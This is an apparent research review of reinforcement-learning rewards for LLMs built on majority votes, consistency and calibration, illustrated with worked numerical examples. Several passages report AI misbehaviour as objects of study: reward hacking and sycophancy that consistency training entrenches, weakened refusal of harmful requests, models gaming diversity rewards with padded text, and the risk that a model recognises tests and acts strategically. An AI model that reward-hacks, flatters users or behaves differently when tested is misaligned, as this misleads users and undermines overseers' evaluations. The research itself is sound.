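*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a benchmark's questions without using the answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the model using 32 of the responses, and the next round takes the most common answer from the updated model's responses.

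In an invented example, a model is asked which planet has the most known moons, and it answers Saturn, which is right, in 60% of its rollouts and Jupiter in 40%. Asked for the capital of Australia, it answers Sydney in 60% and Canberra, which is right, in 40%. On both questions, rollouts that give the majority answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.6 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.49, so each majority rollout gets +0.82 and each of the others gets −1.22. Training therefore pushes the model towards Saturn and Sydney equally hard. The expected reward on either question is the share of rollouts that give the most common answer, so it is highest when they all agree.

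With two more questions like the one about moons, the top answer is right on three questions out of four. We assume that each round of training triples the odds of the top answer.

| Round | Top answer's share | Agreement rate | Accuracy of one response | Share of all errors that are "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 0.52 | 55% | 33% |
| 1 | 82% | 0.70 | 66% | 60% |
| 2 | 93% | 0.87 | 72% | 82% |
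| 3 | 98% | 0.95 | 74% | 93% |

Average accuracy rises by 19 points and approaches 75%, which is what a majority vote with many samples would have achieved without training. But almost all the remaining errors are now stable. Someone who asked for the capital twice would get two different answers 48% of the time before training, but only 5% of the time after three rounds.

Gains in practice can be larger than in the example above. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 47% to 83% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 13% to 40% on AIME 2024, though its accuracy on GPQA fell from 29% to 28%. On every benchmark they compared, the trained model's single responses were more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which could not happen in the example.

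They attribute part of this to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the most common answer, which serves as the label, was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses. Even when the label was wrong, most wrong responses didn't match it, so they correctly received zero reward. On the question about Australia, by contrast, every reward is wrong. The method is safest when wrong answers are already scattered, which is what this report aims for, but it tends to remove that scatter.

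High overall reward accuracy can also hide harmful rewards. *TRUER* (2026) audited the training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 and found that, even late in training, most reward errors were rewards for wrong responses that matched the vote.

### What happens to wrong majorities

The example treats each question separately, but training updates the same weights using many questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this makes wrong votes much less harmful. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Right labels pushed the weights in a shared direction, while the errors from wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made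 right answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them.

Wilson and colleagues also measured how closely the update from corrupted rewards matched the update from the true rewards, using the cosine between them, which is 1 when both point the same way. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random left the cosine at 1. Flipping the same share according to response length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way made it slightly negative. Wrong votes would therefore do more harm if they followed a pattern, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail on widely shared misconceptions. They also expect trouble when training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate. Zuo and colleagues' method does repeat problems, making 10 to 80 passes over each benchmark.

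Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with majority rewards and once with the true answers, using the same problems in the same order. On MATH-500, which was not part of the training, the results after 20 steps were:

| Gain in accuracy | Majority reward | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 24 points | 26 points |
| Majority vote over 64 responses | 3 points | 10 points |

Training without an answer key improved the accuracy of single responses almost as much as training with one, but it corrected far fewer wrong majority answers. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest-level problems. After training with majority rewards, the majority answer was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as resampling alone would correct.

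Training with majority rewards also increased the lead of popular wrong answers over right ones. On the training problems, the average majority reward exceeded accuracy by 0.09 at the start. The two can differ only where the majority is wrong, so the gap between them reflects that lead. The gap grew to 0.15 with majority rewards but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 when training used true answers.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found more damage when they followed individual problems through training with Zuo and colleagues' method. Across three models, 44.5% of the problems were already solvable and stayed so, 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, and 21.6% got worse. On MATH-500, 53.8% of the problems got worse for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct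 and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The problems that got worse for the Llama model cannot all have gone from solved to unsolved, because its average accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 44% to 52%.

On the MATH-500 problems that the Llama model stopped solving or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Once the model got worse on a problem, it rarely recovered. The winning answer often changed from one step to the next before it settled. Responses were right 41% of the time while the winning answer was still changing and only 3% of the time after it settled.

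Lin and colleagues use these changes as a warning sign that they can detect without an answer key. Their method reduces the reward while the most common answer keeps changing, and gives small rewards to other frequent answers. If one answer becomes dominant after these changes, the method often skips the problem in later updates. For the Llama model, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60% to 28% and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24% to 29%.

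Drawing more responses for each vote would not help with wrong majorities, just as more samples do not expose a stable error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. If 40% of responses give the correct answer, Canberra, a vote over 5 responses picks it 32% of the time, and a vote over 65 picks it only about 5% of the time.

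Training can also produce agreement that has nothing to do with the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps on science problems with majority rewards, gave the final answer 0 to two very different problems. On a chemistry problem, its reasoning reached the right answer, 68.4 grams, but all the rollouts ended in 0 and earned full reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that every method that bases its reward on the model's own preferences eventually collapses, in this way or another, whatever the settings.

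Majority rewards therefore help when the most common answer is usually right and training stops in time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) adds that the vote must stay more accurate than a single response in every round, since otherwise the model can't learn from it. Question difficulty matters for the same reason. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. A developer could test these conditions on a small set of questions with known answers, even if the rest of the training data has none.

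### Rewarding a steady path to the answer

The majority reward considers only final answers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, also use how steadily a response heads towards its answer. Their method, CoVo, divides each response into steps. At each step, it calculates how probable the model finds every final answer that appeared among the sampled responses. Two numbers summarise the path:

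- Consistency is the share of steps at which the response's own final answer is the most probable.
- Volatility is how far through the response another answer was last ahead, as a fraction of its length.

Suppose a response has ten steps. Its final answer leads at eight of them, and the last step where another answer leads is the third. Its consistency is then 0.8 and its volatility is 0.3. A response that wavers almost to the end might have a consistency of 0.3 and a volatility of 0.8. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, right responses usually settled on their answer early, while wrong ones fluctuated for longer.

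The simplest reward would be consistency minus volatility, averaged over all responses with the same answer. This gives 0.5 for the steady response and −0.5 for the wavering one. To limit the effect of outliers, CoVo instead treats each response as an arrow whose length is its consistency C and whose angle is its volatility V. The reward is the length of the average arrow:

reward = (1/G) × √[(Σ C cos V)² + (Σ C sin V)²]

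where G is the number of responses that give the answer. This makes volatility less important than the name of the method suggests. If all G responses are equally volatile, the arrows point the same way and the reward is just their average consistency. CoVo also adds a bonus for less predictable steps, which helps to keep the responses varied.

Because the formula averages over G, an answer doesn't score higher just for being common. Canberra could score higher than Sydney, even if fewer responses give it, if those responses reach it more steadily. But a model with a firm misconception will probably go straight to the wrong answer, and if every response gives that answer, there is no other answer to compare it with. CoVo is therefore more likely to correct unstable errors than stable ones.

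CoVo raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 51.2%, almost as much as GRPO with the true answers (51.8%). These accuracies come from responses generated at temperature zero, so they do not show whether the remaining errors became more stable.

Other methods add evidence from outside the original responses. One version of *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses rephrased questions. Its votes stayed accurate, while training on plain majority votes led to a sharp decline. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it.

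### The case for training on consistency

*Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that many failures are hard to see in any single response. In its example, a model agrees with one user who suggests that the flavouring MSG is harmful and with another who suggests that it is safe. Each reply might seem acceptable on its own, and only comparing them shows that the model is following the user.

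One proposal is to train models on groups of responses, using a function φ that scores whether the responses fit together. A developer writes a rule for how the answers should be related when the questions are related in a given way. For sycophancy, the rule is that two prompts that ask the same thing but reveal different opinions should get answers with the same meaning. φ is −1 if the responses break the rule and 0 otherwise, and training raises its average alongside the usual objective. Developers can often check such a rule without knowing the right answer. The approach also covers logical relations, such as the rule that a model should reject statements that contradict a fact it has accepted.

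Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the rules. They reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than writing a good response, and that language models can do the judging. A model might avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that its answers are useless. They would counter this by rewarding helpful and specific answers too, or by limiting how far the model can drift from its starting point.

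They concede that nobody yet knows when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid. But they think a model that explains its own behaviour consistently would be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes uses. They also acknowledge that larger general-purpose models have often made hand-designed constraints obsolete. They reply that those constraints were built into a model's architecture, while their own apply only to its behaviour.

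The paper also considers the safety objection that pressure to be consistent everywhere might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested and act strategically. Pres and colleagues want developers to keep testing for this, but they still expect consistent models to be easier to oversee, because deception is harder to sustain across many related questions.

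These replies do not solve the problem of stable errors. A model that answers that MSG is harmful, whatever the user thinks, satisfies the rule just as well as one that answers that it is safe. When Pres and colleagues apply their framework to calibration, they have to add information about which answers were right, and they note that the model cannot supply that information itself.

### Entrenching existing faults

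Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model already behaves badly. The two researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, first fine-tuned models to show one of four faults:

- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow material such as risky financial advice leads to broader harmful behaviour
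- reliance on spurious correlations, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating
- sycophancy, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors

The study applied seven consistency methods to Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruct version), Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B. In five of the methods, the model produces its own training examples: it picks its most probable response out of three, lets a ranking model choose among responses from different decoding methods, keeps only responses that agree across formats, revises a draft, or scores its own response. The other two, BCT and ACT, train a model to treat a prompt with a biasing cue like the same prompt without it. BCT matches the text of the response, and ACT matches internal activations.

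| Starting fault | Runs | Runs in which it decreased | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% | −55 points | −49 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% | −17 points | −18 points |
| Spurious correlations | 173 | 50% | +10 points | −13 points |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% | +19 points | +10 points |

(The paper gives the total as 602 runs, but these counts add up to 682.)

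Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary and strengthens those that are already stable. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. They also compared the 8B and 70B instruct models' responses to the same prompts, which differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison supports their explanation only indirectly, because it measures how much the two models differ and not how stable either one is.

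The increase in sycophancy depended on the starting model and the training method. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the two Llama base models but fell by 0.2 in the instruct versions. Training on a single temperature-zero response to each prompt, without selection or revision, also did not increase it (−0.7 points). Selecting responses with a separate reward model did, so the problem is not unique to consistency methods. Earlier work with ACT had reduced sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute this difference to the fact that those models usually gave honest answers to prompts without a biasing cue, so training spread the honest answers to prompts with one.

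Consistency training also weakened a safeguard the researchers had not targeted. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before training for consistency, and retesting the model's safety afterwards.

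## Rewarding agreement when right and disagreement when wrong

Majority-vote rewards reinforce agreement even when the shared answer is wrong, as *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out. A developer with an answer key can treat agreement on right answers differently from agreement on wrong ones. The most direct attempt at this so far is Yu and colleagues' Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR).

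### How CSR scores a response

For each training question, CSR samples eight rollouts. GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, judges whether each rollout matches the correct answer and whether each pair of rollouts means the same thing. Each rollout then earns

reward = Q + λ × [Q × p + (1 − Q) × (1 − p)]

Q is 1 if a rollout is right and 0 if it is wrong, p is the share of the other seven rollouts that agree with it, and λ is the weight of the agreement term. A right rollout therefore gets a reward of 1 + λp, which rises as more of the others agree with it, and a wrong one gets λ(1 − p), which falls.

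Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra three times, Sydney four times and Melbourne once. With λ at 1, the average reward is 0.89. The last two columns show how strongly GRPO's update then pushes each rollout up or down:

| Answer | Rollouts | Share of the others that agree | CSR reward | Push with CSR | Push with correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 3 | 2/7 | 1.29 | +1.18 | +1.29 |
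| Sydney | 4 | 3/7 | 0.57 | −0.96 | −0.77 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.32 | −0.77 |

If correctness is the only reward, all five wrong rollouts get the same push. CSR pushes harder against Sydney, which a majority-vote reward would have reinforced. It also reinforces Melbourne, which is wrong too, because Melbourne's reward of 1.00 is above the average. Melbourne would lose this advantage if it became common, so over many updates training should replace one shared wrong answer with many rare ones.

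The three Canberra rollouts all get the same reward. If a question has only one right answer, right rollouts always agree with each other, so the agreement term can't favour one over another. It only widens the gap between the rewards for right and wrong rollouts as right ones become more common. CSR therefore differs from ordinary RLVR mostly in how it treats wrong answers.

The agreement term also can't teach the model which answer is right. Yu and colleagues prove that its average over a group is

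accuracy × agreement of right rollouts + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − agreement of wrong rollouts)

where agreement means the average of p. If nearly all the rollouts are wrong, a model can raise this average by scattering its answers even more. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the agreement term alone reduced accuracy from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 questions. The correctness term is there to prevent this.

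The reward does not always favor right answers. During training, λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 along an S-shaped curve, passing 1 at the halfway point. Suppose one rollout is right and the other seven give seven different wrong answers. None of them agree, so the right rollout earns 1 and each wrong one earns λ. The right rollout earns more when λ is 0.8, but by the time λ reaches 1.2 it earns less, and the update makes the only right answer less likely. Even with two right rollouts and six different wrong ones, each right rollout then earns 1.17, slightly less than the 1.2 for each wrong one.

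Yu and colleagues start λ below 1 because isolated right rollouts are common early in training. Such rollouts probably remain fairly common on hard questions, since only 27% of Llama's responses to the test questions were right even after training. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the researchers lowered the range of λ to between 0.5 and 0.7 after finding that the original range reduced accuracy. If λ stays below 1, a right rollout always earns more than a wrong one in the same group. Raising λ during training seems to matter little, since a constant λ of 1 ended with an expected calibration error of 0.118 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.115 for the S-shaped curve.

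GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the reversal abrupt. In the group with one right rollout, the push on that rollout is +2.65 when λ is below 1 and −2.65 when λ is above 1, however small the difference in reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a related problem in models trained to predict the probability of an event: their predictions went to the highest available value when the true probability was above one half and to the lowest when it was below. The predictions were well calibrated without the division. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) leaves the division out for this reason. CSR keeps it, and Yu and colleagues do not report a version without it.

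### Which answers earn the most

Yu and colleagues do not work out which answer distribution earns the highest reward. The simplified calculation below is not from their paper. It sets λ to 1, assumes that training maximises the average reward, and leaves out the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose a model has credence c in an answer. If it always gives that answer, all its rollouts agree, and each earns 2 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, for an expected reward of 2c. If it instead scatters its responses over many wrong answers, hardly any of them agree and each earns about 1. The model therefore does better by committing to the answer when c is above one half and by scattering when c is below it.

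Mixing the two does not help. If a model gives an answer with probability x and has credence c in it, a response with that answer earns 1 + x if it is right and 1 − x if it is wrong. Taking the average over all answers gives

average reward = 1 + Σ x²(2c − 1)

An answer with credence above one half adds the most to the total when the model always gives it. Every other answer lowers the total, but by less when the model spreads its responses more thinly across different answers.

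| How the model answers | Average reward, credences 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Average reward, credences 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top answer | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| In proportion to credence | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Scattered over many wrong answers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model trained to this maximum would repeat an answer held with 60% credence every time, making it look as certain as one held with 99%. The earlier model, with a credence of 0.95 on half of all questions and 0.55 on the other half, would repeat its answer every time on all of them. Agreement would then rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, although the model's credences could give an AUROC of 0.77.

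When the model's credence in its top answer is below one half, the reward reduces accuracy. A model with 40% credence in its top answer could be right 40% of the time by always giving it, but the reward favours responses that are almost never right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) discusses a similar worry, that a model rewarded for the confidence it states might choose answers certain to be wrong because their calibration is easy to get right. Multiple-choice questions limit this loss because the model can't invent further options. With credences of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the model earns the highest reward by giving the top answer half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time.

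A developer could raise the threshold by raising λ. Committing earns c(1 + λ) and scattering earns λ, so they earn the same when c = λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.44 at the start of CSR's schedule and 0.55 at the end. To make a model commit only when c is above 0.9, λ would have to be 9. A lone right rollout would then earn 1, while each scattered wrong rollout would earn 9.

The reward also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. If all eight rollouts are "I don't know", the judge should count them as wrong and as agreeing, so each earns zero, while eight different wrong guesses earn λ each. Before training, 12.6% of Llama's responses to test questions from HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, were refusals. Training on correctness alone reduced this to 5.3%, and CSR reduced it to 0.1%. Someone who asks the CSR-trained model a question only once gets a confident-sounding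 guess where the original model might have declined to answer.

### What the training achieved

Yu and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining several facts. The models answered from memory and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers tested them on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions and 1,000 each from three datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, MS MARCO (web searches) and NQ-Open (general questions). They sampled 16 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and calculated confidence from semantic entropy.

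| Model | Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, all four | AUROC, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| | Correctness only | 0.308 | 0.257 | 0.809 | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| | CSR | 0.270 | 0.098 | 0.913 | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.236 | 0.305 | 0.841 | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| | Correctness only | 0.255 | 0.301 | 0.837 | 0.258 | 0.782 |
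| | CSR | 0.244 | 0.115 | 0.926 | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.246 | 0.256 | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| | Correctness only | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.794 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| | CSR | 0.298 | 0.097 | 0.871 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

(All three models are instruction-tuned versions. "None" means no training beyond that.)

Agreement became a much better predictor of correctness in all three. On HotpotQA, CSR cut the calibration error by about two thirds. On the other three datasets, it cut the error by an average of 31% and raised AUROC by 8%, so what the models learned about when to vary their answers carried over to new kinds of question. For Qwen on TriviaQA, a cutoff that accepted a tenth of the questions it got wrong also accepted about 70% of those it got right, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

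On HotpotQA, CSR improved accuracy by about 70% as much as correctness-only training did, on average. This fits Ma and colleagues' warning about combining accuracy and calibration in one reward. It also fits the calculation above, since a model that scatters whenever its credence is below one half gives up some right answers. On the other datasets, neither kind of training changed accuracy much.

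One question from NQ-Open asks who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric. The answer is Justice Harlan, and none of the models got it right. Before training, Llama named the comedian George Carlin in ten of 16 responses. After training on correctness alone, it named him in all 16, a stable error with a confidence of 1 when measured by semantic entropy. After CSR, it named Carlin in five responses and ten other people in the remaining 11. Two responses picked at random match 41% of the time for the original model, 100% for the correctness-only model and 9% for the CSR model. Someone who asked the CSR model twice would therefore very likely get two different answers, which would warn them not to rely on either.

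Yu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method. They do not report how many errors were stable before and after training across the whole test set, which would be the most direct measure of success. They also do not report how accurate the most common answer was, so it is unclear whether a majority vote could recover right answers that CSR makes less consistent.

Their AUROC calculation somewhat favours agreement, because they count a question as right only if at least half of the 16 responses are right. A question with widely scattered answers therefore never counts as right, even if the right answer is the most common one. The same rule applies to the original and correctness-only models, so the rule alone cannot explain the improvement. It may exaggerate the improvement, though, because CSR tends to turn weak pluralities into scattered answers.

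The results largely held with measures of agreement other than semantic entropy. The researchers applied four of these to the same responses, and CSR beat both comparison models in 23 of 24 comparisons. Some margins were small. With a simple measure of shared words, for example, Mistral's AUROC was 0.692 after CSR and 0.689 after correctness-only training.

The exception among the four measures is a random forest, a statistical model that the researchers fitted to each version of the language model using labelled answers. For Llama, it gave a calibration error of 0.029 without extra training and 0.031 after CSR. A developer who has labelled answers may therefore be able to correct the calibration without changing the language model. AUROC still rose under this measure, from 0.750 to 0.792 for Llama and from 0.699 to 0.816 for Qwen, so better ranking is a stronger reason to use CSR than better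 calibration.

Yu and colleagues measured a system's accuracy when it answers only the questions on which its responses agree most. They averaged this accuracy over every possible cutoff, from answering almost nothing to answering everything. Compared with correctness-only training, CSR raised the average from 0.507 to 0.555 for Qwen and from 0.599 to 0.639 for Mistral. The gain was smaller for Llama, from 0.622 to 0.636, because the correctness-only version answered more questions correctly overall, which made up for most of its weaker ranking of questions by agreement.

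### How far the results extend

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, run with their reasoning modes off, also improved. Average AUROC rose from 0.759 to 0.827 for the 14B model and from 0.802 to 0.831 for the 32B model. Outside HotpotQA, the 32B model gained little. On NQ-Open, its AUROC rose only from 0.779 to 0.784.

The benefit also shrinks when the model is given text containing the answer. When Qwen2.5-7B received the relevant passages along with distracting ones, training on correctness alone gave an AUROC of 0.767 on HotpotQA, and CSR gave 0.781. The original model's calibration error was already low in this setting, at 0.075, compared with 0.305 when it answered from memory. CSR may therefore matter most when a model has to rely on uncertain recall.

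All the tests used short answers. Longer answers would need a judge to decide whether two paragraphs or programs agree, and the judge's mistakes would become errors in the reward. When the researchers replaced their judge, GPT-4.1 nano, with a rule based on shared words, average calibration error changed by at most 0.01, but AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06. It fell most on MS MARCO, whose full-sentence answers can express the same meaning in different words. The method also needs an answer key and questions on which the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Yu and colleagues estimate that 4,000 to 6,000 questions would be enough for a task of similar difficulty.

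They report no error bars, because repeating the training would have been expensive. Differences like the one between λ schedules could easily be due to chance, but the fall in calibration error appears in all five models and is too large and regular to be chance.

CSR is harder to compare with methods that train a model to state its confidence. Its average AUROC was higher than that of both methods tested, RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, although Rewarding Doubt had a higher AUROC for Mistral on HotpotQA (0.907 against 0.871). CSR's confidence came from 16 samples, while theirs came from a single response at temperature zero. CSR's accuracy is also an average over samples, while theirs is the accuracy of the model's preferred response. RLCR was trained with supporting passages but tested without them. The comparisons with the original and correctness-only models are fairer because all three models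 were sampled the same way.

### Whether agreement remains good evidence

Training on a signal can make it less reliable, as happens with majority-vote rewards. CSR is less vulnerable to this because the model loses reward when it repeats a wrong answer. New questions come without an answer key, so the model must rely on what it has learned about which answers are likely to be right. Results on three unfamiliar datasets suggest that what it learned applies beyond its training data.

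A model trained with CSR could still learn shortcuts. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that on hard problems, a reward for variety is much easier to earn than one for correctness, so it gives the variety bonus only to correct responses. CSR instead rewards variety among wrong responses. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that learned to answer a mathematics question correctly and then add random text, which made its responses look more varied. A CSR model would gain nothing by doing this on right answers, but it might pad wrong answers with different details until the judge counted them as different. Response lengths show no sign of this, as all three models used slightly fewer tokens per question after CSR than before.

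Sampling settings are a more practical problem. Yu and colleagues trained and tested at a temperature of 0.7. CSR teaches the model to vary its answers when it is wrong, which warns users of errors. If a company ran it at temperature zero, the model's wrong answers would become stable again, and users who had been told that stability is a good sign could be misled. Temperatures between zero and 0.7 would also weaken the warning, but less.

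The tests also only repeat the same prompt. A model that varies its answers to one prompt would probably also vary them when someone rewords the question, but nobody has checked whether its right answers stay the same. The results also don't show how the model responds to "Are you sure?", because the training never included a second turn.

Agreement was a less reliable sign of correctness on questions that differed more from the training data. On MS MARCO, every version of Qwen was overconfident where its answers agreed most, and Mistral's calibration error after CSR was still 0.251. Before relying on repeated answers, a developer should measure how often such answers are right on labelled questions like those users will ask, and repeat the check whenever the model or its settings change.

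### Other rewards that use agreement or confidence

Some methods reward correctness and also reward agreement, whether or not the answer is right. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for discouraging lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions about images. The method cuts a response off partway, adds slight noise to the image and has the model finish the response several times. The fewer different answers these continuations reach, the higher the reward. The method worked best when it kept about 80% of the original reasoning and sampled four continuations.

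This reward goes to wrong responses too. Wang and colleagues assume that faulty reasoning leads to more varied answers, which would make consistency a sign of correctness. But if a response misreads the image at the start, every continuation builds on that misreading, and the method may reward a consistent error.

Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by 7.7 percentage points with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO, but by only 0.9 points with GRPO. People who checked samples of 100 right answers found faulty reasoning behind an average of 21, down from 25. The study did not measure whether wrong answers became more stable.

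Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, do treat right and wrong responses differently, but they use the model's confidence within a single response. They look at the numbers that the model calculates in its working, leaving out those copied from the question, and find the one where the next-token probabilities are most spread out. If H is the entropy at that point, then

confidence = e^(−H)

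An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, which gives a confidence of 0.5. In addition to the usual reward for correctness, a right response gets a bonus proportional to this confidence, and a wrong one gets a proportional penalty.

This has much the same flaw as CSR. If the bonus and the penalty have equal weights, a model with credence c in its answer gains (2c − 1) × confidence on average. This gain is largest when confidence is as high as possible if c is above one half, and as low as possible if c is below it. Changing the weights moves the threshold, but the best confidence is still at one extreme or the other.

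The share of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong responses with confidence above 0.5 fell from 24% to 15%, while the share of its right responses above that level rose from 20% to 32%. Before the change, wrong responses were confident more often than right ones were. For Qwen2.5-7B, confident errors fell only from 12.3% to 10.4%. These figures compare two complete training procedures that also differ in their earlier fine-tuning, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

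Wang and Zhang measured the reward's separate effect only on accuracy, which rose by 0.9 to 2.2 points on average. Most of the largest gain came from one dataset of questions about tables. When they used the average or lowest entropy instead of the highest, three of the four models did worse than with no confidence reward. Easy calculations mostly determine the average and the lowest, and confidence in those calculations has little to do with whether the final answer is right.

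Several other methods focus on errors a model has become too sure of. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) found that during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a substantial fraction of wrong rollouts became much more probable than in the starting model. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not solve this, because it also limits useful confidence in right answers. The paper therefore proposes a stronger correction for these errors.

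*SCARL* (October 2026) multiplies the push on each rollout by a factor based on the gap between the model's confidence in the rollout and whether the rollout was right. The factor is always positive, so it can strengthen or weaken a push but never reverse it. In the Australia example, this would prevent SCARL from reinforcing Melbourne for being rare or penalizing a lone right rollout. But SCARL measures confidence by the probability of the whole written response. A model can reach the same wrong answer through many different wordings, each improbable, so this measure can miss a stable error that CSR would catch. The same applies to *C²GSPG* (2025), which aligns a response's average token probability with correctness.

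Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, come closer to penalising errors for being stable. Their method, MEDS, stores internal features of past rollouts, clusters them, and penalises a wrong rollout more if it belongs to a common cluster of errors. CSR uses only the eight rollouts for one question, while MEDS can detect a mistake that recurs across training. MEDS makes the model's sampled behaviour more varied, but it is designed to improve exploration and does nothing to make right answers agree.

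*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) rewards variety only among correct responses. This conflicts with CSR less than it seems to, because a model could reach a right answer in different ways, as this method encourages, and still give answers that agree, which is all CSR requires. A single entropy figure for a model's responses would hide the difference between these two kinds of variety, so *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026) measures variety separately among successful and failed rollouts. Dividing final answers the same way would show whether training had made the wrong ones more varied.

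For questions answered with retrieved documents, *CalibraRL* (2026) combines a reward that depends on confidence with one for declining to answer. The reward for declining changes with how reliably the model answers that question. This avoids CSR's pressure to invent a different wrong answer each time, because the model can earn more reward by declining when none of its candidate answers is likely to be right.

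## Keeping right answers and revising wrong ones when questioned

CSR makes a model's wrong answers vary between separate conversations. But a user who doubts an answer is more likely to question it in the same conversation, where the first answer is still in the model's context. The user may only ask "Are you sure?", which adds no information about the question. They may also suggest another answer or supply evidence, such as a passage from an encyclopedia. These messages call for different replies, and a model that handles one well may handle another badly.

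### What a bare challenge should change

Even when it adds no new information, "Are you sure?" could be weak evidence against an answer if people ask it more often when the answer is wrong. Take the earlier model with credences of 0.6 in Saturn, 0.3 in Jupiter and 0.1 in Uranus, and suppose users question wrong answers twice as often as right ones. When a user questions "Saturn", the model should double the weights of the other two candidates. The weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 then rescale to credences of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, so Saturn and Jupiter are tied. If the model instead started with credences of 0.95 in its answer and 0.05 in a single alternative, users would have to question wrong answers more than 19 times as often as right ones for a switch to make sense. In tests where researchers challenge every answer, the challenge is not evidence that an answer is wrong.

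A challenge gives the model a chance to check its work, so it is reasonable for the model to go through the question again, change its answer only if it finds a mistake, and tell the user how certain the result is.

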